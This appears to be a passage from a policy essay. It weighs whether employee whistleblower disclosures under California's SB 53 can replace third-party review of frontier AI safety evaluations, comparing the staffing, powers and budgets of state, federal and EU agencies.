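As SB 53's opponents pointed out, competent researchers may disagree about risk. Even fairly careful employees could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose they dispute 100 studies, 10 of which are seriously flawed. If they report 80% of the flawed studies and wrongly report 20% of the sound ones, officials will receive 8 good reports and 18 mistaken ones.

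The best reply is that the law requires employees to have only reasonable cause, not certainty, and leaves the recipient to sort the good reports from the bad. But this makes the argument depend even more on officials who can judge a technical dispute.

### The law protects the report

This premise is false in many cases today, because the laws cover dishonesty much better than error and often leave out contractors. Legislators could change that. Bommasani and colleagues suggest considering protection for a broader range of reports, drawing on the idea of "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity.

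A law that protected any good-faith report of weak safety research would make the premise true, but it would have drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues point out that covering contractors and other third parties may require companies to set up more reporting channels. An employer might also find it hard to dismiss a poor researcher who had once criticized a study. These drawbacks seem acceptable, but no legislature has passed such a law for AI.

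### The employee makes the report

In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg argue that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods. They expect people to stay silent under SB 53 because its financial remedies are uncertain.

Even if AI researchers were perfectly protected from retaliation, they could still have a financial reason to stay silent. Many own shares in their employer, and a report that delays a major release could reduce the value of those shares. The report could also hurt colleagues who did nothing wrong.

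On the other hand, a disclosure needs only one person to speak. Anonymous channels lower the risk to that person, and legislators could offer rewards large enough to offset lost shares. These measures would probably produce more reports, though not from every team or in every year. Bommasani and colleagues describe disclosures by employees as happening "under exceptional circumstances", which makes disclosures a poor basis for checking every model.

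### The recipient can judge the report and act in time

No American recipient of whistleblower disclosures clearly has all four things needed to judge a disputed evaluation and act on it: the test logs, access to the exact model, a specialist who could design a better test, and the power to act before the company relies on the result.

The California Attorney General can probably get the logs. The office has already sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in its cybersecurity inquiry, and SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish. But the act gives the office no explicit right to run a model and sets no deadline for examining a report.

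The office will have few people for this work. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, asked for eight posts and about $2.2 million a year to carry out SB 53, according to an April agenda from the Assembly Budget Committee (2026). The new staff would review whistleblower complaints, write the annual report and enforce the act. In the department's similar estimate from August 2025, the eight posts were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. Such a team could easily spot a missing test run, but it probably couldn't judge whether a virology test was too easy.

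The department says it will need outside consultants "with deep technical expertise" and expects them to cost $250,000. In the same agenda, it estimates that experts for cases under a new social media law could charge $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, $250,000 would pay for 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one person's time. METR needed about two months to review one section of an Anthropic risk report, even with the company's cooperation. The budget would probably cover only a few such investigations.

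California has considered building more expertise of its own. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) analyzes a bill that would require the department to recruit or train AI specialists. The department estimated it would need 28 staff and $7 million a year. That estimate covers all of its AI work, not just frontier safety, but it suggests that a full technical team would need many more than eight people.

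**The Office of Emergency Services** has even less. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists two posts and $618,000 a year for the office to set up systems for receiving incident reports and risk summaries. The Legislature's cost estimates for SB 53 left out the office because of late amendments to the bill. The office must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

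In late May, an agenda from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review proposed approving the requests for both agencies. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved them too, though the enacted budget may differ. LawAI recommends that the two agencies get access to specialized expertise and work closely together. It would make sense for them to share one technical team, because an incident report to one agency may be relevant to a whistleblower's complaint to the other.

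**Federal agencies** have more expertise but no clear authority. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic test what its models know about nuclear weapons. Neither clearly has the power to make a developer redo a disputed study. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and act against deceptive claims, but it specializes in consumer protection and competition. Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't specify which agencies may receive reports, so an employee has to guess where a report would be both protected and useful.

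California could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardized risk evaluations, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest states do. But the state's relations with the federal government are poor. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block state AI regulation, and California's Department of Justice filed more than 50 lawsuits against the federal government in about a year. An evaluator whose company plans to release a model next week can't count on the two governments to cooperate quickly.

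**The EU's AI Office** comes closest to meeting the premise, because it has both legal powers and technical staff. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, though only some of them work on the most capable models. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can warn the office about dangerous models below the usual computing threshold. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

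The office's enforcement powers are only months old, and no public case shows how it would handle a disputed evaluation. Its three-month deadline for feedback could also be too long when an employee discovers a flaw shortly before a launch.

| Recipient | Staff | Can demand records | Can test the model | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Eight posts requested for SB 53, plus consultants | Yes, by subpoena | No explicit right | Perhaps through a court, if the company broke a law |
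| Office of Emergency Services | Two posts requested for SB 53 | No clear power | No | No clear power |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Technical specialists | With the company's consent | With the company's consent | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Mostly lawyers and economists | Yes | No explicit right | Perhaps through a court, over deceptive claims |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 for all its work (2025), plus outside experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the EU |

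Supporters of the premise can reasonably reply that many reports require little scientific judgment. If a system card leaves out three bad runs, a lawyer can compare the card with the logs. Investigators can also question the company's own evaluators under oath, who are often the best experts available. California's small team may be enough to handle reports of dishonesty.

If a whistleblower reports that an honest test was too weak, the state's Attorney General would have to hire outside experts to examine the developer's study. That would itself be a third-party review, so the disclosure would only determine which study gets reviewed.

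This suggests a more modest form of the argument, in which officials would order reviews only after a complaint. These reviews would cost less than examining every developer each year and would direct scarce experts to the most suspicious studies. But nobody would examine a flawed study that everyone at the company trusted. The state would also have to find experts and agree on access before the first urgent complaint arrived, which is much of the work of setting up a regular system.

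### Disclosures cost less and expose fewer secrets

The claim about cost is mostly right. The two California agencies together asked for about $2.8 million a year for all their work under SB 53, and the whistleblower rules require little of companies. But this is cheap partly because the agencies have so little capacity to check the science. A fair comparison would include the cost of the experts they would need to do that.

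The claim about secrets is weaker. Fewer files may leave the company, but an employee chooses which ones to take, often in a hurry and without a security expert's advice. A planned review can limit access in advance, as the Illinois audit rules do. The trade groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries could get hold of even the summaries that developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, and a whistleblower's evidence may be far more detailed.

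### Fear of disclosure keeps research honest

Some evidence for deterrence comes from corporate accounting. Jaron Wilde reported in 2017 that companies became less likely to misreport their finances, compared with similar companies, after an employee made a whistleblower complaint. But these companies had already faced a complaint, so the finding is weaker evidence on whether the possibility of one is enough to deter misreporting.

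The legal threat to a large AI developer in California is small, because the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The trade groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation before facing a penalty. This grace period might get some studies corrected faster, but it would remove most of the remaining reason to get them right the first time.

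Companies probably fear bad publicity more, as OpenAI's quick retreat over its exit agreements suggests. However, California law doesn't explicitly protect disclosures to the press. Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the Attorney General's anonymized annual report to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. The public may never learn which company misled it unless the state sues.

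Fear of whistleblowers could also make research worse, because a company might let fewer people see the results, write less down or avoid tests that could embarrass it. But LawAI points out that a company has a reason to tell its staff when it has reported an incident, because an employee who reasonably believes it has failed to do so may report the incident to the Attorney General.

The biggest weakness is that deterrence affects only what people know they are doing. The threat of a report can discourage a manager from deleting bad runs, but it can't help him notice a mistake that he and all his colleagues have missed. At most it might make the company check its work more carefully, perhaps by hiring outside reviewers.

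### Who actually defends substitution

Nobody seems to argue publicly that disclosures can fully replace review. The people and groups closest to that view mostly support whistleblowing as an addition to other oversight, or as the best tool available for now.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is the clearest example. Governor Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the work around the time he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In the final version of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know and others check it. They treat whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation as parts of a single package.

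They also expect a deterrent effect, but not from whistleblowers alone. In their view, companies would compete to be safer if they had to disclose their safety measures and outsiders verified them. Without verification, a company could look safe by publishing a confident but badly designed study.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a safe harbor that would protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits when they test models in the public interest. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for this protection in an open letter in March 2024. A safe harbor would let outside researchers do some checking without an invitation from the company, but they still couldn't see internal studies.

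Some legal scholars see whistleblowing as an answer to corporate secrecy. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026, written around 2019), Katyal argues that people harmed by biased algorithms often can't examine them because companies treat the algorithms as trade secrets. She looks to whistleblowing and other private forms of accountability because legislators have been reluctant to act, though she still thinks greater regulation would be desirable. Her subject is civil rights, not catastrophic risk.

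Bullock and Arnold come closest to treating whistleblowing as the main practical option in the United States, since they saw little prospect of mandatory audits. But they expect whistleblowers to remain a key source of information however good the government's other sources become, which is an argument for having both kinds of source. Ronickher and Rothberg treat whistleblowers as a fallback, writing that society will have to rely on them "in the absence of meaningful oversight".

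Bullock and Arnold name Martin Casado and Dean Ball among the supporters of light regulation who welcomed whistleblower bills, but they don't report that either man thinks such laws make review unnecessary. Ball has proposed a voluntary form of outside review, in which frontier developers certified by government-authorized private bodies would get some protection from lawsuits.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade groups that opposed SB 53 cited two statutes to argue that existing whistleblower law was enough. One, section 6310 of California's Labor Code, covers unsafe working conditions, not dangers to the public. The other was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they wrongly described as protecting reports of substantial dangers to public health. The groups didn't offer stronger whistleblower protection in exchange for fewer audits.

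Anthropic supported SB 53 after legislators had removed the audits. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure requirements instead of technical rules like those in SB 1047, which it considered too prescriptive. It didn't argue that reports from employees could do an auditor's work.

People who want mandatory audits have usually asked for whistleblower protection as well. Senator Wiener included both in SB 1047 and in the July 2025 draft of SB 53. The audits were removed as the result of a political compromise, and for a while California in effect relied on whistleblower protection in place of audits.

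### Could audits make whistleblower protection unnecessary?

The reverse claim, that review can replace disclosures, also has some merit. An auditor with full access, expertise and a duty to report could catch honest errors that no employee would notice, and nobody would have to risk their career.

Auditors usually see only what the company shows them. If managers have deleted a bad result, only the people who saw it can tell an auditor to look for it. American law has required listed companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, yet the SEC has paid awards to more than 444 whistleblowers since its program began.

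Audits also give employees something new to report. An auditor may ignore a problem to keep a customer, and a company may mislead its auditor. The July draft of SB 53 would have fined auditors up to $10,000 for each violation, but officials would first have to learn of the misconduct, and in many cases the only witnesses would be employees of the auditor or the developer.

The FRONTIER Act could test this if, as Americans for Responsible Innovation says, it would require audits without giving whistleblowers a legal route to report problems. An employee who saw a manager hide files from an auditor might then have to rely on older laws.

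Review and disclosure together catch more flaws than either does alone, even if neither is very good. Suppose reviews catch half of all serious flaws and disclosures independently catch a third. Together they would catch two-thirds, since the share they both miss is ½ × ⅔, or one-third. The real benefit could be larger because they tend to catch different things, with employees more likely to expose a hidden result and reviewers more likely to notice a bad method that everyone at the company accepts.
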